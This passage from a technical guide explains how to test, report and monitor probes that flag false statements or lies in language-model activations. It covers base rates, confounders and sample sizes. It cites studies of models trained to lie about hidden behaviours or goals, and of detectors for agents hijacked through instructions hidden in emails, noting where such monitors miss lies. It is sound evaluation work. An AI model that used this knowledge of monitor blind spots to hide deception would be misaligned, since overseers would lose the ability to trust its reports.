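Even a small share of such text can dominate the false alarms. Suppose that 80% of a model's harmless output is factual and 20% is fiction or code, and that a probe flags 1% of the factual part and 30% of the rest. The overall false-positive rate is

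0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 30% = 6.8%

With the running example's recall of 37% and a base rate of 2%, precision falls from 43% to 10%. About 88% of the false alarms come from the fiction and code.

Raising the threshold can keep false positives down, but it sharply reduces recall. If the fiction and code score exactly like false statements, keeping the overall false-positive rate at 1% requires a threshold of 3.65 instead of 2.33, and recall falls from 37% to 5%. Running the probe only on factual claims would be better, if another classifier can pick them out.

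### Hard questions or false answers

A probe can also get a high score by recognising which questions are hard for a model, without detecting which answers are false. Balancing true and false statements within each topic guards against this when a dataset builder writes the statements, but a model's own answers are rarely balanced this way.

Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, shows how AUROC mixes the two abilities. If a share λ of the pairs of wrong and right answers come from the same question, then

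AUROC = λ × AUROC within questions + (1 − λ) × AUROC between questions

A score that depends only on the question ties on every pair of answers to the same question, so its AUROC within questions is exactly 0.5. If a test set has one answer per question, λ is 0 and the overall AUROC can't show whether the probe has learned anything about individual answers.

Bulut reconstructed a published probe that uses activations at the first four tokens of a model's reasoning to predict whether it will solve a mathematics problem. The probe's overall AUROC was 0.849. Bulut also measured AUROC within problems, using 22 problems that had 256 attempts each and enough of both right and wrong attempts. There it was 0.496, which is about chance. The probe's predictions tracked how hard each problem was but barely predicted whether a particular attempt would succeed. These probes read the start of a reasoning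 process, so the result may not carry over to probes that read a finished statement.

Factual questions can also reveal how difficult they are. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, used a small text encoder with no access to Llama 3 8B's activations to predict whether Llama would answer correctly. Given only the question, the encoder achieved an AUROC between 0.67 and 0.83, depending on the dataset.

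The highest figure came from ParaRel, a set of factual questions on which Llama's accuracy varied greatly by subject. A probe on Llama's own activations scored 0.89 on it. When Seo and colleagues used different subjects for training and testing, the probe's score fell to 0.70 and the question-only classifier's fell to 0.58. The question alone could provide most of the probe's original advantage over chance, but the probe's lead over the question-only classifier grew from 0.06 to 0.13 when the subjects differed, so the activations did contain information beyond the subject.

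Tests within questions also give mixed results. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports that its probe ranked answers to the same question well above chance, but its score was lower than its overall AUROC on every dataset. *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition* (2026) found that one of three detectors lost noticeably more performance than the other two when tested within questions on TruthfulQA, while all three lost little on another dataset.

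Comparing answers to the same question doesn't remove every confounder. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), a probe scored the correct answer higher than the incorrect one in 74% of pairs. But in one of the study's two sets of questions, the correct answer usually reached its conclusion later than the incorrect one. The probe ranked 76% of those 185 pairs correctly, but only 52% of the 52 pairs in which the correct answer did not come later, so it may have been detecting the timing.

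A probe that detects hard questions can still help a user decide which answers to check, but it can mislead them when the relationship between difficulty and error changes. If a new model learns the obscure facts that its predecessor got wrong, the probe will keep flagging statements about them. If the model makes a rare mistake on an easy subject, the probe will probably miss it.

### Position and Simpson's paradox

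A base rate that varies with position in a text can reverse the apparent meaning of a signal. *HaloProbe* (Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues, 2026) studies models that describe images and sometimes mention objects that aren't there. Earlier work had found that models pay more attention to the image when they name real objects than when they name invented ones.

For LLaVA-1.5-7B, Zohrabi and colleagues found the same difference when they averaged over 5,000 images. But when they compared words at the same position in the description, the invented objects usually received as much attention as the real ones, or more. Attention to the image falls as a description goes on, and invented objects tend to appear later, which lowers their average. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in combined data disappears or reverses within the groups that make it up.

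Some invented numbers show how the reversal works:

| Position | Real objects | Their average attention | Invented objects | Their average attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 80 | 0.50 | 20 | 0.55 |
| Late | 20 | 0.20 | 80 | 0.25 |
| All | 100 | 0.44 | 100 | 0.31 |

The invented objects get more attention at both positions but less overall, because most of them come late, where attention is lower. Balancing the classes across the whole dataset doesn't help, since this dataset already has 100 of each.

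Repetition had a similar effect. Models attend more to the image when they first mention an object, and they mention real objects again more often than invented ones. Among first mentions, the difference in attention between real and invented objects largely disappeared.

As a remedy, Zohrabi and colleagues first balance real and invented objects within each combination of position and repetition. They train one classifier on this balanced data, where position and repetition alone can't predict the label. They train a second on the natural data to estimate the label's probability from position and repetition only, then multiply the odds from the two classifiers. This is the usual base-rate correction, but with a separate base rate for each combination.

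Suppose a balanced truth probe gives two statements, at different positions in the stream, each a 90% probability of being false. If 5% of statements at the first position are false, the corrected odds for the first statement are 9 × 0.05/0.95, which is a probability of 32%. If 40% of statements at the second position are false, the corrected probability for the second is 86%. A single correction for the whole stream would give both statements the same probability.

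The grouping made a large difference in HaloProbe. In one of the settings tested, 15.6% of descriptions still contained an invented object after another model edited out the objects that the detector flagged. The figure was 41.8% without position and repetition, and 23.2% with both but without the balanced training and separate prior. These results show that the method can work, but they don't show how much it would help a truth probe, because they concern image descriptions and a detector that uses attention.

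The method still assumes that within each group, the activation distributions for true and for false statements each stay the same. This is weaker than assuming it for the whole stream, but the assumption fails if, for example, a new model's errors are more plausible at every position.

### A baseline without activations

If a classifier that sees only the text does as well as a probe, the probe's high AUROC is poor evidence that it has found anything in the activations beyond the wording. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) compared 22 detectors with a simple measure of word overlap between correct and hallucinated answers. On HaluEval, a widely used set of such answers, that measure alone reached an AUROC of 0.98.

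Their own activation probe, DRIFT, scored 0.96 on HaluEval but 0.62 on answers that the model had written freely. As a rule of thumb, they treat a detector's result as a likely artefact of the dataset if its AUROC is within 0.05 of the text measure.

Some probes still beat the text measure, but a good result on one collection of answers didn't guarantee a good result on another. On HaluBench, a probe of Azaria and Mitchell's kind scored 0.91, compared with 0.77 for the text measure. On RAGTruth, where people had checked answers based on source documents, the same kind of probe scored 0.46, slightly worse than chance.

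The 0.05 rule is only a screen, because two classifiers can have the same AUROC and use different information. A more direct test is to add the probe's score to the text-only classifier and see whether it does better on new questions. When Bulut did this with signals from the first 512 tokens of a model's reasoning, AUROC rose by 0.026, with a 95% interval from −0.054 to 0.167, so the test was too small to rule out a useful gain.

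Very simple features, such as answer length, also belong in the comparison. *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.36 for answer length on TriviaQA, which is below chance. Reversing the sign gives 0.64, so length carried information about which answers were correct, and a probe could have used it.

### Checking the assumption

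Four checks cover most of these failures. None is enough alone.

| Check | Failure it reveals | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Score histograms for true and false statements, in the test and in the stream | scores of either class have moved or spread | kinds of statement too rare to show up |
| AUROC and error rates within each topic, question or position | probe recognises difficulty or topic | confounders within a group, such as timing |
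| Text-only classifier with the same training and test split | wording or length predicts the label | text features that the classifier can't represent |
| Small labelled sample from the stream | any large change in error rates | rare kinds of error |

A builder needs labels to make these histograms. Without labels, the builder can check only whether the stream's scores look like a mixture of the test's two histograms, and a misleading stream can pass that check. In the last row of the section's opening table, 10% of statements are false and another 18% are true but score like false ones, so the stream has the same histogram that prior shift would produce at a base rate of 28%.

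A labelled sample allows a sharper test using Platt scaling. The builder fits

log odds in use = A × (log odds from the balanced probe) + B

If the probe was calibrated on balanced data and only the base rate has changed, the slope A is 1 and the intercept B is the log odds of falsehood in the stream. In the running example, if false statements score 1 lower than during calibration, A falls to 0.5. If all statements score 1 lower, A stays at 1 but B is 2 higher than the log odds of falsehood. If a fifth of true statements score like false ones, no straight line fits, and even the highest-scoring statements have only a 36% chance of being false.

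A small random sample gives a much more precise estimate of the false-positive rate than of recall. Among 500 statements at a base rate of 2%, about 490 are true, which is enough to measure a false-positive rate of 15.9% to within about 3 points. Only about 10 are false, and if the probe flags 8 of 10, the 95% confidence interval for its recall runs from 49% to 94%.

To learn more about recall, a builder can divide the stream into bands by score, label some statements from every band, and weight each result by the size of its band. Labelling extra statements from the high bands finds false ones faster. The builder also has to label statements from the low bands, because these contain the plausible errors that the probe scores as true. If 1% of the statements in a low band are false, finding three of them takes about 300 labels.

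## Testing at realistic base rates and reporting the result

The most direct way to test a probe for a stream that is 2% false is to label a random sample of that stream. The sample has the right mix, but 1,000 statements contain only about 20 false ones. If the running example's probe flags 84.1% of false statements, a test on 20 of them measures its recall only to within about 16 percentage points.

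A builder can get tighter estimates by testing on a higher share of false statements than the stream contains and using weights to correct for the difference. Suppose a test has 160 false and 840 true statements. To estimate results at a base rate of 2% false, the builder gives each false statement a weight of 0.02/160 and each true one a weight of 0.98/840. The weighted share of flags that are correct is then the precision at 2%, which equals the figure from Bayes' rule.

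The next table compares three ways to use 1,000 labels in the running example, with the threshold at 1 and a known base rate of 2%. The last three columns give 95% intervals.

| Test | False | True | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision at 2% false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 20 | 980 | ±16 points | ±2.3 points | 7.9% to 12.1% |
| 16% false | 160 | 840 | ±5.7 points | ±2.5 points | 8.4% to 11.4% |
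| Even split | 500 | 500 | ±3.2 points | ±3.2 points | 8.1% to 11.7% |

The even split measures recall best, but 16% false measures precision best. With n_F false and n_T true statements, the log odds that a flag is correct have a variance of about

(1 − true-positive rate)/(n_F × true-positive rate) + (1 − false-positive rate)/(n_T × false-positive rate)

The false-positive rate is usually small, which makes the second term large, so most of the labels should go to true statements. In the running example, the best share of false statements is 16% at a threshold of 1 and 12% at a threshold of 2.33, and these shares don't depend on the base rate in use.

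Finding 160 false statements by random sampling would take about 8,000 labels. Sampling by score band, as described earlier, finds them with fewer labels. The false statements still have to come from that stream, because adding sentences with swapped cities would narrow the interval but measure recall on a different kind of falsehood.

### How many true statements a test needs

Suppose a probe flags half the false statements in a stream that is 2% false. Its precision is 51% if its false-positive rate is 1%, and 91% if the rate is 0.1%. Distinguishing these two false-positive rates requires thousands of true statements in the test set.

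By the 3/n rule given earlier, a probe that flags none of n independent true statements has a false-positive rate below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. In *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening*, Mandap and colleagues (2026) apply this limit to detectors of AI-written text and calculate that claiming a rate under 0.1% requires 2,995 documents without a false alarm. A truth probe needs the same number of true statements, or about 4,740 if it flags one of them. The builder has to choose the number in advance, because the formula doesn't hold for a test that continues until the result looks good.

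A smaller test without false alarms is still informative about higher false-positive rates. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) shows this for benchmarks of 520 prompts that try to provoke harmful answers. By the same arithmetic, a probe is about 14 times as likely to raise no false alarms on 520 true statements if its false-positive rate is 0.5% as if it is 1%. It is only 1.3 times as likely to do so at 0.05% as at 0.1%, so the test hardly helps to tell those two rates apart.

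Setting a threshold also requires a minimum number of true statements. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested probes that monitor AI agents and would set a threshold only with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate was within its limit. Even with the threshold at the highest score of any harmless case, this requires at least 59 independent harmless cases for a 5% limit and 29 for a 10% limit. One benchmark had only 23, so Gao set no threshold for it.

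Another benchmark, AgentDojo, had 100 such cases, but thresholds meant to give at most 10% false alarms gave 18.7% to 20.0% on the test cases. Gao calculates that chance alone would produce a gap this large less than 0.2% of the time, so the 100 cases probably differed from the test cases. Adding more cases like those 100 would not have solved this problem.

### Related statements

These sample sizes assume independent statements. If a test set has 3,000 true sentences, made from 30 templates with 100 sentences each, and errors within a template have a correlation of 0.1, the formula given earlier for claims from the same answer shows that the set gives about as much information as 275 independent sentences. A test with no false alarms then supports an upper limit of 1.1% on the false alarm rate, instead of the 0.1% that 3,000 independent sentences would support. Mandap and colleagues warn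 that texts by the same author, or from related prompts, can cause the same problem.

The bootstrap described earlier gives valid intervals if the builder resamples whole templates, conversations or sources. The builder should also keep each of these groups entirely in the training data or entirely in the test data. Gao found that 207 of the 969 requests in one published test set also appeared in its training set.

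Grouping also affects the false-positive rate when users act on whole answers or tasks. With a 5% rate per step, the rate for a ten-step task could be from 5% to 50%, depending on how the errors cluster. Testing more steps won't narrow this range unless the builder also counts errors by task.

### A worked model from another field

*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) gives a good example of how to test at low base rates, although its detectors are not truth probes. They read records of the tools an AI agent used, rather than a model's activations, and look for signs that an attacker has taken control of the agent, for example through instructions hidden in an email. A positive is therefore a hijacked session rather than a false statement.

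Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven earlier evaluations. Attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples, and none of the evaluations varied that share. They then tested their own detectors on 831 hijacked and 825 harmless sessions from AgentDrift, a synthetic benchmark. The harmless sessions included 225 "hard negatives", which are difficult to tell from attacks.

The researchers set each threshold to catch 80% of the hijacked sessions in the training data. They measured the error rates on the whole test set and used them to calculate precision at lower attack rates.

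| What the detector reads | AUROC | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision at 2% attacks | Alerts per 1,000 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour, such as the number of tools used | 0.830 | 79.5% | 28.4% | 5.4% | 294 |
| Behaviour and tool names | 0.879 | 77.1% | 19.2% | 7.6% | 203 |
| Behaviour and the order of tools | 0.936 | 68.2% | 4.5% | 23.8% | 58 |
| Full text | 0.999 | 76.3% | 0 of 825 | at least 77% | 15 |

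The second detector, with an AUROC of 0.879, would raise about 12 false alerts for every correct one. The third has lower recall but three times the precision, because it wrongly flags far fewer harmless sessions.

The mix of harmless sessions affected precision as much as the attack rate did. The second detector flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless sessions and 38.7% of hard negatives. At a 2% attack rate, its precision would be 11.7% if all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 3.9% if all were hard negatives. A truth probe's precision could vary similarly between plain facts and fiction, so it is hard to interpret without a description of the true statements used in the test.

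An earlier version of the study discarded hijacked sessions until the test set had the target attack rate. With 825 harmless sessions, it could keep only 17 of the 831 hijacked ones at a 2% rate. Discarding the rest made the second detector's interval 2.46 times as wide as it was with reweighting.

Reweighting a test set to a realistic base rate doesn't make its examples realistic. The full-text detector did well on the benchmark because the sessions followed templates. For example, the token "2026" appeared in 74% of the ordinary harmless sessions in the training data and 5% of the hijacked ones. On recorded agent runs from AgentDojo, the same detector had an AUROC of 0.52, about as good as guessing.

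### What to report

A report on a truth probe should include the following items.

| Item | Reason |
|---|---|
| Training mix and test mix, with counts before and after balancing | users need the training mix to correct probabilities, and readers need the test mix to interpret accuracy, F1 and precision |
| Source of the threshold: the data, the rule and the unit scored | thresholds chosen on test data make results look too good, and those from other text may give a different false-positive rate |
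| True- and false-positive rates at that threshold, with intervals and the number of independent groups | readers can calculate precision for their own base rate |
| Precision at several stated base rates | the real rate is uncertain, and precision can change tenfold between plausible values |
| Calibration on statements not used in training | correcting for the base rate makes overconfident probabilities more harmful |
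| Composition of both classes, including exclusions and labelling errors | error rates are averages over different kinds of statement |

*Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends reporting precision across a plausible range of base rates, with separate figures where the rates differ, for instance by the action a caller requests. Someone building a truth probe could likewise report separate figures for familiar and obscure topics.

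The mix of lies in the false class can matter as much as the base rate. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), only 271 of 2,979 deceptive test responses from an 8-billion-parameter model were spontaneous, and the rest followed an instruction to deceive. Across two model sizes, the lie detectors had AUROCs of 0.90 to 1.00 on instructed lies but 0.53 to 0.72 on spontaneous ones. A detector with an AUROC of 1.00 on instructed lies and 0.61 on spontaneous ones would still score 0.96 on this mix, despite being of little use against spontaneous lies.

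Labelling errors limit how low a measured false-positive rate can go. Hollinsworth and colleagues estimate that 0.74% of the labels in their training data are wrong. If a test set had this error rate in both classes, a perfect detector would appear to have a false-positive rate of 0.74% and, at a 2% base rate, a precision of 73% instead of 100%.

Excluding examples can make a test easier or harder than ordinary use. Casademunt and colleagues kept the 100 questions, out of 960, that a censored model had answered least accurately, which raises the share of false responses. When testing lie detectors, they left out responses for which their measures of honesty disagreed, which removes borderline cases that a deployed probe would still have to score.

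### One lie probe checked against the list

Cooney and colleagues give enough detail to check one of their probes, Did-You-Lie, against this list. They ask a model whether it lied in its last message and apply the probe to the activations at its yes-or-no answer. On models prompted to lie, the probe's median balanced accuracy was 0.81 and median AUROC was 0.87. On 13 models trained to lie about a hidden behaviour, the medians fell to 0.65 and 0.75.

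For training, Cooney and colleagues asked models which country a city is in and told them to be honest, to lie and then confess, or to lie and then deny it. Two of the three instructions require a lie, so the share of lies in the training data depends on how often each instruction was used and what was filtered out. The balance is clearer in the prompted test, where every question appears once with an instruction to be honest and once with an instruction to lie.

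The threshold follows the 1% rule for ordinary chat described earlier, with the same follow-up question added. An auditor would want to check the false-positive rate on honest answers about a model's own behaviour, and this threshold doesn't guarantee that rate will be 1%. The set about deliberately poor mathematics has only 50 honest control questions, so even if the probe flagged none of one model's answers to them, the upper confidence limit on the false-positive rate would be 5.8%.

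This uncertainty greatly affects precision. If the false-positive rate is 1%, a balanced accuracy of 0.65 implies a recall of 31%, and precision at a 2% base rate is 39%. If the false-positive rate is 10%, the same balanced accuracy implies a recall of 40%, and precision at that base rate is only 8%. Cooney and colleagues also plot true-positive rates, so readers can estimate the false-positive rate for each group of models. Each group has only two to seven models, and the error bars show variation between them, not the sampling error for any one model.

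They report no measure of calibration, so a user shouldn't treat the probe's scores as probabilities. They describe the composition of the lies well: trivia in the prompted test, and seven hidden behaviours in models based on Qwen 3.5 and 3.6. They kept only lies for which the model's written reasoning showed that it knew the truth, so the results don't show how well the probe detects lies without such reasoning.

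Cooney and colleagues also trained a new probe for every model. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) recommends reporting how one unchanged probe performs across conditions, alongside the results for any retrained probes. Without that comparison, a developer can't tell how a probe trained before a hidden behaviour appeared would perform afterwards.

The probe carries some information about trained lies, and more than the other activation probe in the study, but the results don't show what share of its flags would be right in an audit. An unflagged denial is weak evidence that a model has no hidden behaviour.

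Other probes can do better than this one. Hollinsworth and colleagues later trained larger probes on 163,016 transcripts, half of them containing falsehoods, and tested them on two models that both denied having the same hidden goal. One model was lying and the other was honest. Their best probe for this test caught 94% of the lies with a false-positive rate of 3%, using a threshold chosen on data like its training data. If those rates hold in use, its precision is 3% at a base rate of 0.1%, 39% at 2% and 78% at 10%. At the 2% base rate, it matches the Did-You-Lie probe's precision in the more favourable case and has three times the recall.

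### Monitoring after release

Once a probe is in use, the share of statements it flags is the easiest thing to track. In the running example, with a base rate of 2%, that share is 17.2%. If the probe scores 10,000 independent statements a week, the share will differ from 17.2% by more than 0.7 percentage points by chance in only 5% of weeks.

An alarm at that limit would still go off at least once in 93% of years, even if nothing had really changed. Widening the limit to three standard errors, or 1.1 points, reduces this to 13%. Statements from the same conversation vary together, so the limit should be even wider if the sample has many statements per conversation.

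Many monitoring systems compare the whole distribution of scores with an earlier one. The population stability index, a common measure, sorts scores into bins and adds up

(share now − share before) × log(share now / share before)

*When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) simulated 30 days of monitoring and found that this index often gave false alarms on batches of fewer than about 200 samples. A rough calculation supports this. With ten equally filled bins, a large reference set and an alarm threshold of 0.1, random variation alone would trigger the alarm in about 35% of batches of 100 samples and 2% of batches of 200.

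*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026) points out that a real change in the scores is not necessarily harmful. Suppose the share of statements flagged by the running example's probe rises from 17.2% to 19%. The base rate could have risen to 4.6%, or the false-positive rate to 17.7%. An audit of 200 flagged statements can usually distinguish the two, because about 41 would be false in the first case and 18 in the second. The people checking shouldn't know which statements the probe flagged, since that could influence their judgement.

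An audit of flagged statements doesn't show how many false statements the probe misses. Of the 10,000 statements in the running example, the probe leaves 8,277 unflagged, and 32 of these are false. If a builder checks 500 of the unflagged statements and finds two false ones, the 95% interval for the number of false statements among all 8,277 is 9 to 120. Since the probe caught 168 false statements, the corresponding interval for recall is 58% to 95%.

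*Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) calculates that an audit that finds no misses must check about 3N/m of N unflagged items to show with 95% confidence that fewer than m of them are misses. Showing that there are fewer than 20 misses among 8,277 unflagged statements would therefore take about 1,240 labels. The paper also proves that no valid method can reduce the number of labels needed by more than a constant factor.

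The combination of signs shows what needs to change.

| Sign | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| More flags, and a larger share of them correct | base rate has risen | correct the probabilities for the new rate |
| More flags, and a smaller share of them correct | false-positive rate has risen | set a new threshold using recent true statements, and retrain if the classes now overlap more |
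| More false statements among the unflagged, with a steady base rate | recall has fallen | look for new kinds of error and add them to the training data |
| Corrected probabilities no longer match the audits | calibration has changed | repeat Platt scaling on recent labels |
| Reviews or misses have become more expensive | different costs | recalculate the threshold from the costs |

Resetting the threshold to keep the share of statements flagged constant needs no labels, but it can make the probe miss a larger share of false statements when they become more common. If the base rate in the running example rises from 2% to 10%, keeping the share flagged at 17.2% means raising the threshold from 1 to 1.25, which lowers recall from 84% to 77%.

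Abbasi and colleagues tried a similar reset on agent sessions from new domains, using 200 unlabelled sessions. The reset lowered the false-positive rate from 50–72% to 22–31% for the detector that uses behaviour and tool names. For the detector that uses the order of tools, recall fell to 12–27%, assuming a 2% attack rate. They recommend checking thresholds on local traffic before trusting the alerts.

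The probe needs a new test before each new version of the language model is released, because the same sentence can produce different activations in the new version. The builder can run the old labelled statements through the new model to check whether the probe still works on them, but testing it on the new model's own errors requires new labels.
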